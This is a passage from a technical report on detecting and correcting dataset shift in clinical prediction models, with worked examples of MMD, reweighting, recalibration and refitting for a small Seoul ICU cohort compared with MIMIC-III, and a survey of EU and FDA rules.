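Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) finds this difference, because it compares whole patients. It starts with a measure of how similar two patients are, usually

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between their features and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. K is 1 for identical patients and close to 0 for very different ones. The analyst then takes the average similarity of two patients from the first hospital, adds the average similarity of two patients from the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity of one patient from each.

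In the example, old and light are coded as 1, young and heavy as 0, and σ is 1. Two patients from the same hospital are either identical (K = 1) or differ in both features (K = 0.37), so their average similarity is 0.68. Two patients from different hospitals always differ in exactly one feature (K = 0.61). The squared MMD is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.15. Identical populations would give 0. To test for significance, the analyst shuffles the hospital labels many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the original.

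The MMD value has no clinical unit and depends on σ and on how the analyst scales each feature. Chang and Kuo, who used MMD to check their ventilator simulator against real records, set σ from the median distance between patients, a common choice. A large MMD also doesn't show which features differ.

### A classifier that tells the hospitals apart

The third method is a membership model like the one Debray and colleagues recommend, but without outcomes among its inputs. The analyst trains it on some of the pooled patients to predict whether each comes from the source or the target, and calculates its AUROC on the rest. For MIMIC-III and Seoul, weight alone would give an AUROC of about 0.82, and adding other features could only make the two cohorts easier to separate. The analyst can then examine the features the model relies on most, some of which will reflect artefacts of recording. For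 example, the model could identify some Seoul patients by age alone, because MIMIC-III has no ages between 92 and 105.

The classifier also gives a number for each patient that other methods need. If g is the predicted probability that a patient with features x comes from the target, then

how much more common x is in the target = g/(1 − g) × (source patients ÷ target patients).

When Seoul patients are pooled with MIMIC-III, they make up 5% of the total, so a type of patient with g = 5% is about equally common in both datasets, relative to their size, and one with g = 14% is about three times as common in Seoul.

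### Why significance is a poor alarm

All three methods can give a statistically significant result for a difference too small to matter. Chang and Kuo compared MIMIC-IV and eICU with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Even for heart rate, which had the smallest gap of their five variables (D = 0.035), the p-value was below 0.001.

For two bell curves of equal width, a D of 0.035 corresponds to a standardised mean difference of about 0.09. Differences below 0.1 are usually considered negligible. If heart rates have a standard deviation of 18 beats per minute, the averages differ by about 1.6 beats per minute, too little to change how a clinician would treat a patient.

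The p-value is small because the sample is large. The study had 10,633 stays in MIMIC-IV and 3,877 in eICU. With one reading per stay, a D of 0.035 would give a p-value of about 0.002, so the researchers must have counted several readings from each stay. Readings from the same patient resemble one another, and treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. With 24 readings per stay treated this way, any D above about 0.005 would be significant. At a hospital with 599 patients, the same D of 0.035 against MIMIC-III would not be significant, because the threshold would be 0.057.

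### Harmless and harmful shifts

A shift is harmful if it makes a model's predictions or recommendations worse by more than the hospital is willing to accept. Whether it does depends on the model as well as the patients. The same change in training data, from MIMIC-IV to eICU, barely affected six of Chang and Kuo's seven ventilator policies but made the seventh perform far worse.

The harm from a shift can also depend on its direction. The Toronto mortality model in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* transferred well from academic to community hospitals, but in the other direction its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and MMD between two groups of patients are the same in both directions, so neither could be used to predict this difference from the features alone.

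A harmful shift can also leave the usual summary figures unchanged. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives an example of a disease in two age groups of equal size. In the source population, 20% of younger people and 40% of older people have it. In the target population, the figures are 10% and 50%. The overall rate is 30% in both, so a hospital that monitored only that rate would miss the shift.

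In this example, symptoms stay equally common among people of the same age and disease status, so Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. When the model predicts a 50% risk, the true risk in the target population is 60% for an older patient and 31% for a younger one. If symptoms don't depend on age once disease status is known, separate tests of age and symptoms would find no difference either. MMD or a classifier could still detect the shift, because symptoms have become more common among older people and less common among younger ones. If only the age mix changed, the distributions of both features would change but the predictions would stay correct.

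Whether a shift is harmful sometimes depends on the tolerance. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, alerts from the sepsis model at a German community hospital rose gradually from 11.9% of cases in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, starting before the pandemic. Sepsis affected 1.7% of cases in both years. The researchers think the increase is probably linked to longer patient records. At the study's second hospital, which specialises in heart disease and diabetes, the alert rate stayed near 13%.

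The net benefit, which didn't change significantly, is

correct alerts per case − false alerts per case × t/(1 − t),

where t is the risk threshold for an alert. The threshold was 2.67%, which implies that one correctly flagged patient is worth about 36 false alerts. On that scale, the 53 extra alerts per 1,000 cases cost about as much as missing 1.5 sepsis patients out of 17. A ward whose staff have to answer 172 alerts per 1,000 cases instead of 119 might count the cost differently. Hospitals should therefore agree on the tolerated number of alerts, and on the tolerated errors in ranking and calibration, before they switch a model on.

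### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

Under covariate shift, a hospital can estimate how badly a model will do on its patients without knowing any of their outcomes. It learns from the source data how large the model's errors are for each kind of patient, then averages those errors over its own patients.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this to outcomes that are only partly recorded. For example, a hospital knows whether a patient's troponin (a sign of heart damage) was high only if a clinician ordered the test. Clinicians choose whom to test, so the tested patients are a biased sample. The method has three steps:

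1. Among source patients with a recorded outcome, fit a model μ(x) of the average error for patients with features x.
2. Apply μ(x) to every patient at the new hospital, and average the results.
3. Check μ(x) against the actual errors of the source patients, and add a weighted average of what it got wrong.

The weights in the third step have two parts. The first comes from the source-or-target classifier and gives more weight to kinds of patients who are common at the new hospital. The second is one divided by the probability that clinicians recorded the outcome, so if they test one in four young patients, each tested young patient counts four times. The correction makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes because the remaining bias depends on the error in μ(x) multiplied by the errors in the weights. If each is off by about 10%, the bias is on the order of 1%. The second part of the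 weights is unnecessary for an outcome that every record contains, such as death in the hospital.

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU by training a model at hospital 208, whose patients are close to the database's average in age and ethnicity, and estimating its error at three other hospitals. Hospital 443 has younger patients and more African American patients, hospital 199 has a typical age profile and more white patients, and hospital 283 has older patients and more patients of "other" or unknown ethnicity.

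The first experiment used real patients and simulated outcomes, so the researchers knew the true error. They made older patients more likely to have the outcome and less likely to have it recorded. The new estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for the patient mix was biased everywhere, and one that corrected only for missing outcomes was biased at the three hospitals with different patients. The new estimator's advantage in typical total error was smaller. One of the simpler methods did about as well at hospitals 443 and 199, and the uncertainty at 283 was too large to rank the methods.

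The second experiment used real laboratory results from the first 12 to 24 hours. The estimated error changed substantially between hospitals for low blood oxygen and for BNP, a marker of heart strain. It changed much less for troponin and a marker of muscle damage. For BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, the error measured at the source was significantly lower than the new estimate. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because the untested patients have no results.

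The simulated outcomes followed the same rule at every hospital, so covariate shift held by design. In a separate simulation without that assumption, every estimator became more biased as the outcome risks moved apart. This is the main obstacle in practice, because an estimate based on covariate shift would miss most of a loss in performance like that of the Amsterdam kidney-injury model in eICU. Poor estimated performance is therefore a good reason to stop early, although a good estimate is weak evidence that the model is safe.

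The method also needs enough source patients who resemble the local ones. If body weight is normally distributed in both groups, matching MIMIC-III to Seoul on weight alone would reduce the effective sample size from 11,114 patients to about 4,100. Matching on age, severity and sex as well would reduce it further.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Once a model is in use, a hospital can repeat the same comparisons on new patients. The Toronto study developed a routine for this, using records from 2010 to August 2020. Every 24 hours, its model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

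The researchers first compared detection methods on artificial shifts created by adding random noise or swapping features. They tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, MMD and a classifier, among others, with several ways of condensing the features. MMD applied to the mortality model's predictions worked best. This is useful in practice because a change in a feature the model ignores doesn't raise an alarm.

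The method detected shifts in patients younger than 65, with larger shifts at younger ages, and in patients admitted from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals. It found no significant shift between men and women. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, it detected no shift. At another hospital, it detected changes in how many tests staff ordered for BNP and for D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting. Both changes worsened the model's performance. For example, AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease after the BNP change. A change in how many tests staff order can therefore harm a model more than a change in the test itself.

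The researchers found no shift when they tested the pandemic period as a whole, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A long window can hide a short crisis, but a short window contains few patients. The researchers got the best results for deciding when to update the model by testing 1,000 encounters at a time with a p-value threshold of 0.01. Seoul's registry enrolled about 200 sepsis patients a year, so a 14-day window would contain about eight, and collecting 1,000 would take about five years.

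Even this routine would miss a new treatment that halved mortality among patients with the same vital signs and laboratory results, because the predictions would stay the same but would all be too high. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical AI, therefore recommends combining such indirect signals with periodic revalidation on data from new patients, and checking subgroups separately because stable averages can hide a decline in some of them.

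Outcomes also become harder to interpret once staff act on a model's alerts. Suppose the model correctly predicts 30 deaths among 100 patients, and the alerts help doctors save five of those 30. Observed mortality is then 25%, so the model appears to overestimate risk. Comparing these outcomes with those from the silent run, when nobody saw the alerts, would help distinguish the effect of the alerts from a distribution shift.

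### What 599 patients can show

With outcomes, a hospital can measure a model's performance directly, but small cohorts give wide margins of error. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which the German study also used, gives the standard error of an AUROC of A from the number of patients who died (n₁) and survived (n₂):

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

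The Seoul data has 144 deaths and 455 survivors. If the true AUROC is 0.80, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives Q₁ = 0.667, Q₂ = 0.711 and a standard error of 0.024, so the 95% interval is about ±0.046. The average AUROC loss in published transfers, 0.037, is smaller than that margin.

Suppose a model's true AUROC is exactly 0.80 at its source and 0.763 in Seoul. The hospital's 95% interval would exclude 0.80 only about one time in three. Detecting such a drop four times out of five would take about 2,100 patients, or more than ten years of enrolment at the registry's pace.

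The margins are much wider for subgroups of the cohort. The table uses an assumed AUROC of 0.80 and mortality of 24% in every group. The lightest group is the one-sixth of the cohort expected to weigh less than 44 kg.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 599 | 144 | 0.024 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Women | 222 | 53 | 0.039 | 0.72–0.88 |
| One year's patients | 200 | 48 | 0.041 | 0.72–0.88 |
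| Lightest patients | 100 | 24 | 0.058 | 0.69–0.91 |

Among the lightest patients, a true AUROC of 0.80 could easily be measured as 0.70 or 0.90. A hospital that reported "no significant difference" for this group would have learned almost nothing about how the model performs in the patients whose weight differs most from that of the source's patients. The same applies to women, and a yearly check of the whole cohort would be no more precise than the check for women.

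An error in the average predicted risk is easier to detect. With 599 patients, the standard error of the observed mortality is 1.7 percentage points. If a model predicted 29% mortality on average and 24% of patients died, as could happen if it mistook sedation for coma, the difference would be almost three standard errors. For the 100 lightest patients, the standard error is 4.3 points, so a difference of the same size could easily be due to chance. A small hospital should therefore check calibration first, and pool subgroup results with similar hospitals where it can.

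### Who is expected to check

Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must use data that reflect, as far as the system's purpose requires, the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use it. The developer of a sepsis model trained in Boston and sold to a hospital in Amsterdam would have to consider how Dutch patients and care differ from those in Boston. The Act also makes the hospital responsible for the suitability of any input data it controls.

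These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that postponed many of them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI embedded in regulated products, which include medical devices. The Commission may also limit the Act where sector-specific laws already contain similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, so medical-device law may end up replacing parts of it. The amendment also makes subgroup checks easier, because it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

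The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, covers the whole life of an AI device in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), but this guidance is still a draft and not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

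In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to list the sites, sample size and demographics of their development data on the label. It also asks for performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity and geographic site, with confidence intervals, and for monitoring instructions where safe use depends on the user's monitoring. The agency warns that a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex" but define it differently. A hospital could use such a label to see how many light or very old patients the developer had tested, though weight isn't on the draft's list of example subgroups. The FDA's separate guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and covers device changes that the manufacturer plans in advance.

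Regulation is less settled for models that hospitals build themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, neither treating them as commercial devices nor leaving them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Responsibility for monitoring models is also unclear inside hospitals. An interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, found that drift was a common problem, and one participant described a model that worked well for one group and failed for others.

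The Toronto team followed TRIPOD+AI, a more specific checklist from 2024 for researchers who publish prediction models. Researchers are expected to identify differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility rules, outcomes and predictors, and to compare the distributions of important variables. They are also expected to justify the size of the study, which for a cohort of 599 would mean stating how large a drop in performance the study could detect.

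## Correcting a model for local patients

A hospital whose patients differ from those a model was trained on can adjust the model's training, inputs, or predictions. Some methods need no local records, some need patients' features but not their outcomes, and the rest need outcomes for a few hundred to tens of thousands of patients. The table lists the methods in that order.

| Method | Local data needed | What it can repair |
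|---|---|---|
| Training on several outside databases together | None | Differences of a kind already present among those databases |
| Quantile matching | Features | Differences in units and recording |
| Reweighting the source patients | Features | Covariate shift |
| Recalibration | Outcomes for a few hundred patients | Label shift, and concept shift that moves everyone's risk in the same way |
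| Refitting or fine-tuning an outside model | Outcomes for hundreds to thousands | Much concept shift |
| Training a new model | Outcomes for thousands to tens of thousands | Any shift |

A hospital with a private cohort can use all of these methods without releasing any patient records, because it can download the public databases and do the analysis on its own computers.

### Training on several databases at once

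Pooled training fits one model to the patients of several hospitals, so a relation that holds in only one of them, such as a local habit of testing lactate, has less influence on the model. When Rockenschaub and colleagues trained on three databases and tested on the fourth, the pooled model mostly ranked patients about as well as the best model trained on a single database, with exceptions for kidney injury. This helps a new hospital, which can't know in advance which single database would suit it best.

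*Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) describes the same pattern in a larger collection. The task was to predict decompensation, a sudden deterioration, within 24 hours. For Bern, gradient-boosted trees (a model that adds up many small decision trees) reached an AUROC of 0.928 when trained on all the other databases, compared with 0.911 for the best model trained on just one of them. For eICU, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.922 and 0.923.

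Pooling helped calibration less. Rockenschaub and colleagues' pooled models often overestimated risk at the new hospital, even after recalibration on patients from the training databases.

The same team tried five algorithms designed to make models work at new hospitals, but none consistently beat ordinary pooled training. GroupDRO, for example, gives more weight to whichever hospital currently has the largest error. CORAL trains a neural network to represent patients from different hospitals in statistically similar ways, and VREx penalises differences in error between hospitals.

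The largest gain came from VREx, which raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754, about half the gap to the local model's 0.826. But for the same outcome, VREx lowered the AUROC by 0.054 in Amsterdam, 0.089 in MIMIC-IV and 0.148 in eICU. A hospital without outcome data couldn't tell whether VREx would help or hurt. GroupDRO was the safest choice. It was never significantly worse than ordinary training and was significantly better in two of 12 experiments, but its largest gain was 0.015. With 60 comparisons and a significance threshold of p < 0.1, about six differences would have qualified by chance.

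The result is similar within one hospital over time. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, divided MIMIC-IV into four periods between 2008 and 2019. The average age and the share of women barely changed, but a sepsis model trained on the first period had an AUROC 0.090 lower in the last one. Changes in care or recording are therefore more likely causes than age or sex.

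Across the four outcomes studied, ordinary retraining on all the data up to 2016 raised the AUROC in the last period by as much as 0.049. The special algorithms did no better overall. Some of them also used the features, but not the outcomes, of 100 to 1,500 patients from the last period, and the number of patients made no meaningful difference. When the researchers chose each algorithm's strength on held-out data, the best setting was often so weak that the algorithm had almost no effect, and stronger settings didn't help.

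### Anchor regression

Londschien and colleagues had more success with anchor regression, which penalises a model for being wrong on average in any one database. It chooses the model that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (γ − 1) × Σₑ nₑ r̄ₑ²,

where yᵢ is a patient's outcome, ŷᵢ is the prediction, nₑ is the number of patients in database e and r̄ₑ is the model's average error there. With γ = 1 the second term vanishes, which leaves ordinary regression.

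Suppose two databases have 100 patients each. Model A has a total squared error of 90, with average errors of +0.3 in one database and −0.3 in the other. Model B has a total of 95, with average errors of +0.1 and −0.1. Ordinary regression selects A, which has the lower total. With γ = 5, the penalty adds 4 × 100 × (0.09 + 0.09) = 72 to A and 8 to B, so B has the lower total, 103 compared with 162.

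The reasoning is that a model with a similar average error everywhere relies less on relations that change between hospitals. For linear models, theory guarantees protection against larger shifts of the same kind as those among the training databases, up to a size set by γ. Londschien and colleagues extended the method to boosted trees, which have no such guarantee.

The tests compared both versions on nine databases with about 400,000 patients. For predicting creatinine a day ahead, boosted trees with the penalty had about 1% less squared error in four of the databases and about 3% less in a Chinese children's hospital. These percentages are small, but for some databases, a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match the improved version.

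The gains varied, and γ is hard to choose. The researchers chose it by leaving out one training database at a time, which usually gave a value between 1 and 4. They consider this reasonable for typical databases but too small for the least similar ones. The method therefore gives the least help to hospitals that are very different from the public databases, which have the most to gain from a large γ.

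### Quantile matching

Quantile matching replaces each local value with the source value at the same rank:

x′ = F_source⁻¹(F_local(x)),

where F_local(x) is the share of local patients with a value of x or less, and F_source⁻¹ finds the source value with that same share below it. A lactate at the hospital's 90th percentile becomes the source's 90th percentile.

Matching works well when two hospitals record the same thing on different scales. For example, if one hospital records norepinephrine doses as the salt and the other as the base, and the true doses are similar, matching removes the factor of two even if nobody at either hospital knows about the difference.

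Quantile matching does harm when the patients themselves differ. If weights are normally distributed, matching Seoul to MIMIC-III would change a weight of 57 kg to 83 kg and one of 71 kg to 108 kg. A treatment policy that had learned to recommend less fluid for light patients would then rarely do so, because few patients would appear light. The coma score is harder to judge. Matching would raise Seoul's average from 9.9 to about 12.5, which is right if Seoul's staff score sedated patients differently and wrong if more of the patients are really in a coma. An analyst has to decide whether to match each feature, using knowledge of how each hospital records it.

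Namvar, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *STREAM*, tested the method on two American databases. They trained a model for ICU mortality on 158,294 eICU stays and applied it to 84,517 MIMIC-IV stays. With data from the first eight hours, the AUROC was 0.863 in eICU. In MIMIC-IV it was 0.790 without matching and 0.798 with it, so matching recovered 0.008 of a loss of 0.073. The gain from matching was no larger at the later time points.

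The researchers argue that matching can't inflate the AUROC because it keeps patients in the same order on every feature, but a model combines many features, and stretching one can reorder the totals. Their direct comparison is better evidence. It also suggests that differences in the scale of individual features cause little of the loss between these two databases, although the researchers had already converted the units by hand in the unmatched version.

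Quantile matching is easy to do with 599 patients because it doesn't need their outcomes. It is least reliable at the extremes, because the outermost 1% of values for each feature comes from only six patients. Extreme values are often the ones that matter most in intensive care.

### Reweighting the source patients

Reweighting leaves the local data alone and changes how much each source patient counts in training. The weight is

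w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x),

which says how much more common a kind of patient is at the new hospital than in the source. An analyst can get it from the source-or-target classifier used to detect a shift. With bell curves for body weight, a MIMIC-III patient of 46 kg would count 4.1 times in a sample matched to Seoul, and one of 57 kg 3.2 times. A patient of 83 kg would count 0.27 times and one of 110 kg about 0.001 times.

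Since the heavy patients now hardly count, the effective sample size falls. For weights that don't add up to 1, it is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

If a feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ (source) and s₂ (target), matching on it divides the sample size by

s₁² / (s₂ √(2s₁² − s₂²)) × exp((m₁ − m₂)² / (2s₁² − s₂²)).

For body weight the divisor is 1.41 × 1.94 = 2.73, so the 11,114 MIMIC-III patients are equivalent to about 4,100. For a yes/no feature present in a share p of source patients and q of target patients, the divisor is q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p). If the features are independent, their divisors multiply.

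| Feature added to the matching | Divisor | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11,114 |
| Weight | 2.73 | about 4,100 |
| Age | 1.02 | about 4,000 |
| SOFA score | 1.10 | about 3,600 |
| Sex (44% to 37% women) | 1.02 | about 3,500 |
| Coma score | 1.90 | about 1,900 |

Weight and the coma score account for almost all of the loss. The last row overstates the loss because SOFA already includes the coma score. Matching on the coma score instead of SOFA would leave about 2,100. The other rows are also approximate, since real weights have a long upper tail.

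Even 1,900 is three times Seoul's own 599, so matching on these few features is practical, but matching on every feature is not. When a feature follows bell curves of equal width in the two populations, matching on it divides the effective sample size by exp(d²), where d is the standardised mean difference. With 42 independent features that each differ by only 0.3, the divisors multiply to 44 and leave the equivalent of about 250 patients.

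Reweighting also helps only when the model can't fit every kind of patient at once. If a model already predicts risk correctly for both light and heavy patients, reweighting only makes its predictions noisier. A simple linear model gains more because it has to trade accuracy on some patients for accuracy on others, and the weights determine which patients it fits better.

### Where reweighting fails

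Reweighting can't add patients the source database lacks. MIMIC-III has no ages between 92 and 105, so no weighting can make its patients represent a 95-year-old in Seoul. Very light patients are also scarce. If weights were normally distributed, 10% of the Seoul cohort and 4% of the MIMIC-III cohort would be below 40 kg. If the true MIMIC-III share were 1%, about 110 patients would have to represent a tenth of the Seoul cohort.

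The reverse direction, from Seoul to Boston, is worse. The formula gives a finite divisor only when the target's standard deviation is less than 1.41 times the source's, and Boston's is 1.84 times Seoul's. The weights then grow so fast in the tails that no number of Seoul patients would give a stable estimate for a population with so many heavy people.

Reweighting also fails under concept shift, when patients with the same recorded features have different risks at the two hospitals. In Boston, an adult who weighs 50 kg may often have lost weight to cancer or another long illness, while in Seoul that weight is ordinary. Suppose 35% of such patients die in Boston and 24% in Seoul. Reweighting would give the most influence to these Boston patients, whose death rate is misleading for Seoul, and the reweighted model could be worse for Seoul than the original.

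### Reweighting a treatment rule

Reweighting can also adapt a treatment rule. Wang, Wentzlof and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, used it to move a rule for sepsis patients from MIMIC-III to eICU. The rule uses a weighted sum of 13 features, including age, body weight, blood pressure and several blood tests, to determine whether to put a patient on a ventilator.

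The researchers weighted 20,955 MIMIC-III patients so that their features matched those of 21,995 eICU patients, while keeping the weights as even as possible. They then searched for the rule with the highest estimated survival. The estimate combined a model of survival with a correction for how likely doctors were to ventilate each patient. Estimated survival was 76.2% with the weights and 72.2% without them.

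The four-point difference is weak evidence that the weighted rule would save more lives. The unweighted figure may describe survival among MIMIC-III's patients, while the weighted figure describes survival among patients like eICU's. In that case, part of the gap would only reflect a difference in how ill the patients were. The researchers also treated deaths as available only in MIMIC-III, so they did not check their results against outcomes in eICU, although Pike and others have used eICU's record of deaths in hospital.

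The assumptions are doubtful as well. The method requires that the data include everything that influenced both the doctors' decision and survival, but the researchers had to drop blood oxygen, one of the most important measurements in deciding whether to ventilate, because too many values were missing. Readmission, one of the features they did match, was recorded for 32.8% of patients in MIMIC-III and 4.8% in eICU. This gap is so large that it probably reflects how the databases define a readmission. Matching on readmission alone would reduce the effective sample size by about a quarter to correct a difference that may not exist between the patients.

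The method did much better in a simulation where its assumptions held by design. In both populations, treatment helped only people who were under 41 and taller than 55 inches. No straight-line rule can describe that group exactly, so the best line depends on which patients are common. The best possible line chose the right treatment for 94.5% of the target population, compared with 93.6% for the line learned from the source with weights and 86.0% for the one learned without them.

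### Recalibration

Recalibration needs outcomes, but not many. It keeps the model and corrects its predictions afterwards with two numbers, a and b:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the model's prediction and p′ the corrected one. An analyst first keeps b at 1 and chooses the intercept a so that the average prediction equals the hospital's observed event rate. If the predictions are also too extreme or too timid, the analyst fits the slope b as well. A slope below 1 pulls predictions towards the middle, and one above 1 spreads them out.

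Adding a to the intercept multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, e^a. Bayes' rule gives a correction of this form under label shift, so changing the intercept fully corrects label shift. It also corrects any concept shift that multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor.

Recalibration doesn't change the AUROC as long as b is positive, because patients stay in the same order of predicted risk. It could not have raised the AUROC of the pooled kidney-injury model in Bern, which was 0.143 below the local model's.

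Correcting only the intercept can also fix the average prediction and leave every individual prediction wrong. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are sedated and a model treats sedation as coma, so it predicts a 34% risk of death for them and 24% for the rest. The true risk is 24% for everyone. The average prediction is 29%, and multiplying all the odds by 0.77 (a = −0.26) lowers it to the correct 24%. But the predicted risk is now 28% for the sedated patients and 20% for the others, whose predictions were right before the correction.

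In *External Validation of Mortality Prediction Models for Critical Illness*, Cox, Wiersema and colleagues improved the calibration of published models by re-estimating only each model's intercept and slope. They set out to test 43 models but could test only 11, because the publications or their two cohorts lacked the information needed for the others. The 11 models had AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.83, and most were poorly calibrated. After the researchers fitted new intercepts and slopes on one cohort of 1,075 patients, calibration in a second, Finnish cohort of 2,901 improved to at least moderate.

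The correction therefore helped in a cohort that was not used to fit it. Some of the error must have been common to both cohorts, perhaps because some of the models were decades old. A hospital that recalibrates on enough of its own patients should do at least as well.

Pike's results show why a hospital needs to check calibration even when the AUROC is good. His MIMIC-III model with observation patterns ranked patients more accurately in the later Boston data than in eICU. But the calibration slope was 1.25 in Boston and 1.11 in eICU, so its predictions needed more correction in Boston. Boston's fitted intercept of 0.47 raises a prediction of 50% to 61%.

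Pike also tested whether recalibration can make up for missing measurements. Within eICU, adding observation patterns to a model with trends lowered the log loss by 0.004, but this advantage disappeared when he deleted half of each patient's measurements at random. Recalibrating both models on equally thinned records restored a little over half of the advantage. When he deleted three quarters of the measurements, recalibration restored no clear advantage. When he deleted the last 12 hours of measurements, the model with observation patterns stayed worse than the model without them, even after recalibration.

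Retraining on thinned records fully restored the advantage but made the model worse on complete records. Mixing the two models' predictions worked better than recalibrating the model that used observation patterns. The best mixture relied less on observation patterns as the records became thinner, but Pike used 10,909 patients to fit it.

### Recalibrating with 599 patients

Seoul's 144 deaths are enough to fit an intercept and a slope. If the predicted log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard errors of both are about 0.10, so a slope of 1.25 would be distinguishable from 1 but a slope of 1.11 would not. Given this uncertainty, an analyst might reasonably fit only the intercept unless the slope is clearly different from 1.

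Isotonic regression is a more flexible alternative. It fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct predictions that are too high at one end and right at the other, but it has many more values to estimate. Namvar and colleagues compared it with the slope-and-intercept formula on eICU, using roughly 25,000 stays for calibration. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 3.7 percentage points to 0.5 with the formula and 0.2 with isotonic regression. With 599 patients, isotonic regression would probably lose this small advantage, because each step would be based on only a few deaths.

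A cohort of this size is too small to correct a subgroup separately. Among the 100 lightest patients, the standard error of the intercept would be about 0.26, so the correction to their odds could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.7.

A hospital can't recalibrate a treatment policy the way it can a prediction model, because its records hold no outcomes for doses that nobody gave. It has to correct the inputs, the dose units or the training instead.

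### Retraining on local patients

When an imported model ranks patients poorly, the hospital has to use local outcomes to change how the model relates its inputs to risk. de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, did this with a commercial model certified for sale in Europe. The model estimates the chance that a patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving the unit. Its developers had trained it at a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78, and the researchers applied it at one in Leiden.

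Patients at the two hospitals looked very similar. The average age was 63 in Amsterdam and 62 in Leiden, women made up 31% and 34% of patients, and the average body mass index was 26.4 in both. Yet the AUROC in Leiden was 0.72 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.76). After the researchers retrained the model on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015, it reached 0.79 on patients from 2018 and 2019. Adding data from 2016 and 2017 to the training set did not change this.

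The Amsterdam model had therefore learned something that didn't fit Leiden's patients, despite the similar averages. The researchers suspect that differences in the recorded features and in care were the cause. When retraining, they also used a slightly different list of features and added some on severity and medical specialty, so part of the gain may come from those changes.

Retraining benefited patients less than one would expect from the change in AUROC. At a risk threshold of 5%, the net benefit was about 0.030 for the recalibrated Amsterdam model and 0.035 for the retrained model. The difference is equivalent to correctly flagging five more patients per 1,000 with no additional false alerts.

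Leiden had 10,052 admissions and 577 events. Seoul's registry would need about 50 years to enrol as many patients. Even Leiden had too little data for some groups. Among internal-medicine patients, for example, the retrained model's AUROC was 0.62, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.79.

### Refitting with the outside model as a starting point

A hospital with fewer patients can start from the imported model and move it only as far as the local data justify. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues choose the coefficients β that minimise

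Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α ‖β − β_source‖²,

where the sum runs over local patients and the second term is the squared distance from the imported coefficients. A large α keeps the imported model almost unchanged, while a small one lets the local patients decide.

For boosted trees, the method keeps each tree's splits (such as whether lactate is above 4) and replaces the values at the ends of the branches with a blend of the old values and ones fitted to local patients. Branches that no local patient reaches keep their old values. The hospital chooses the weighting of the blend by cross-validation, which means fitting on four fifths of its patients, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been used for testing.

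To find out when refitting helps, the researchers drew random groups of patients from each database, starting with 25 people, and compared three models. With very few local patients, the imported model worked best unchanged. With more, the refitted model was best. With a great many, a model trained only on local patients did as well as the refitted one, so the outside data no longer helped.

For five of the main databases, the outside model performed as well as a local model trained on 1,500 to 15,000 patients, and outside data stopped helping once there were 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. If Seoul resembled these five, its 599 patients would be too few to train a better model alone, and refitting would be the method to try first. Outside data are much less useful for less similar hospitals. In the Chinese children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients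 for predicting lactate or creatinine.

A local mortality model would probably need more patients to match an imported one than these figures suggest. Londschien and colleagues predicted events hour by hour, so each patient supplied many examples. Amsterdam's data for circulatory failure, for instance, include 217,280 examples from 8,129 patients, or about 27 each. In a model of 90-day mortality, each patient supplies only one outcome.

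### Fine-tuning and foundation models

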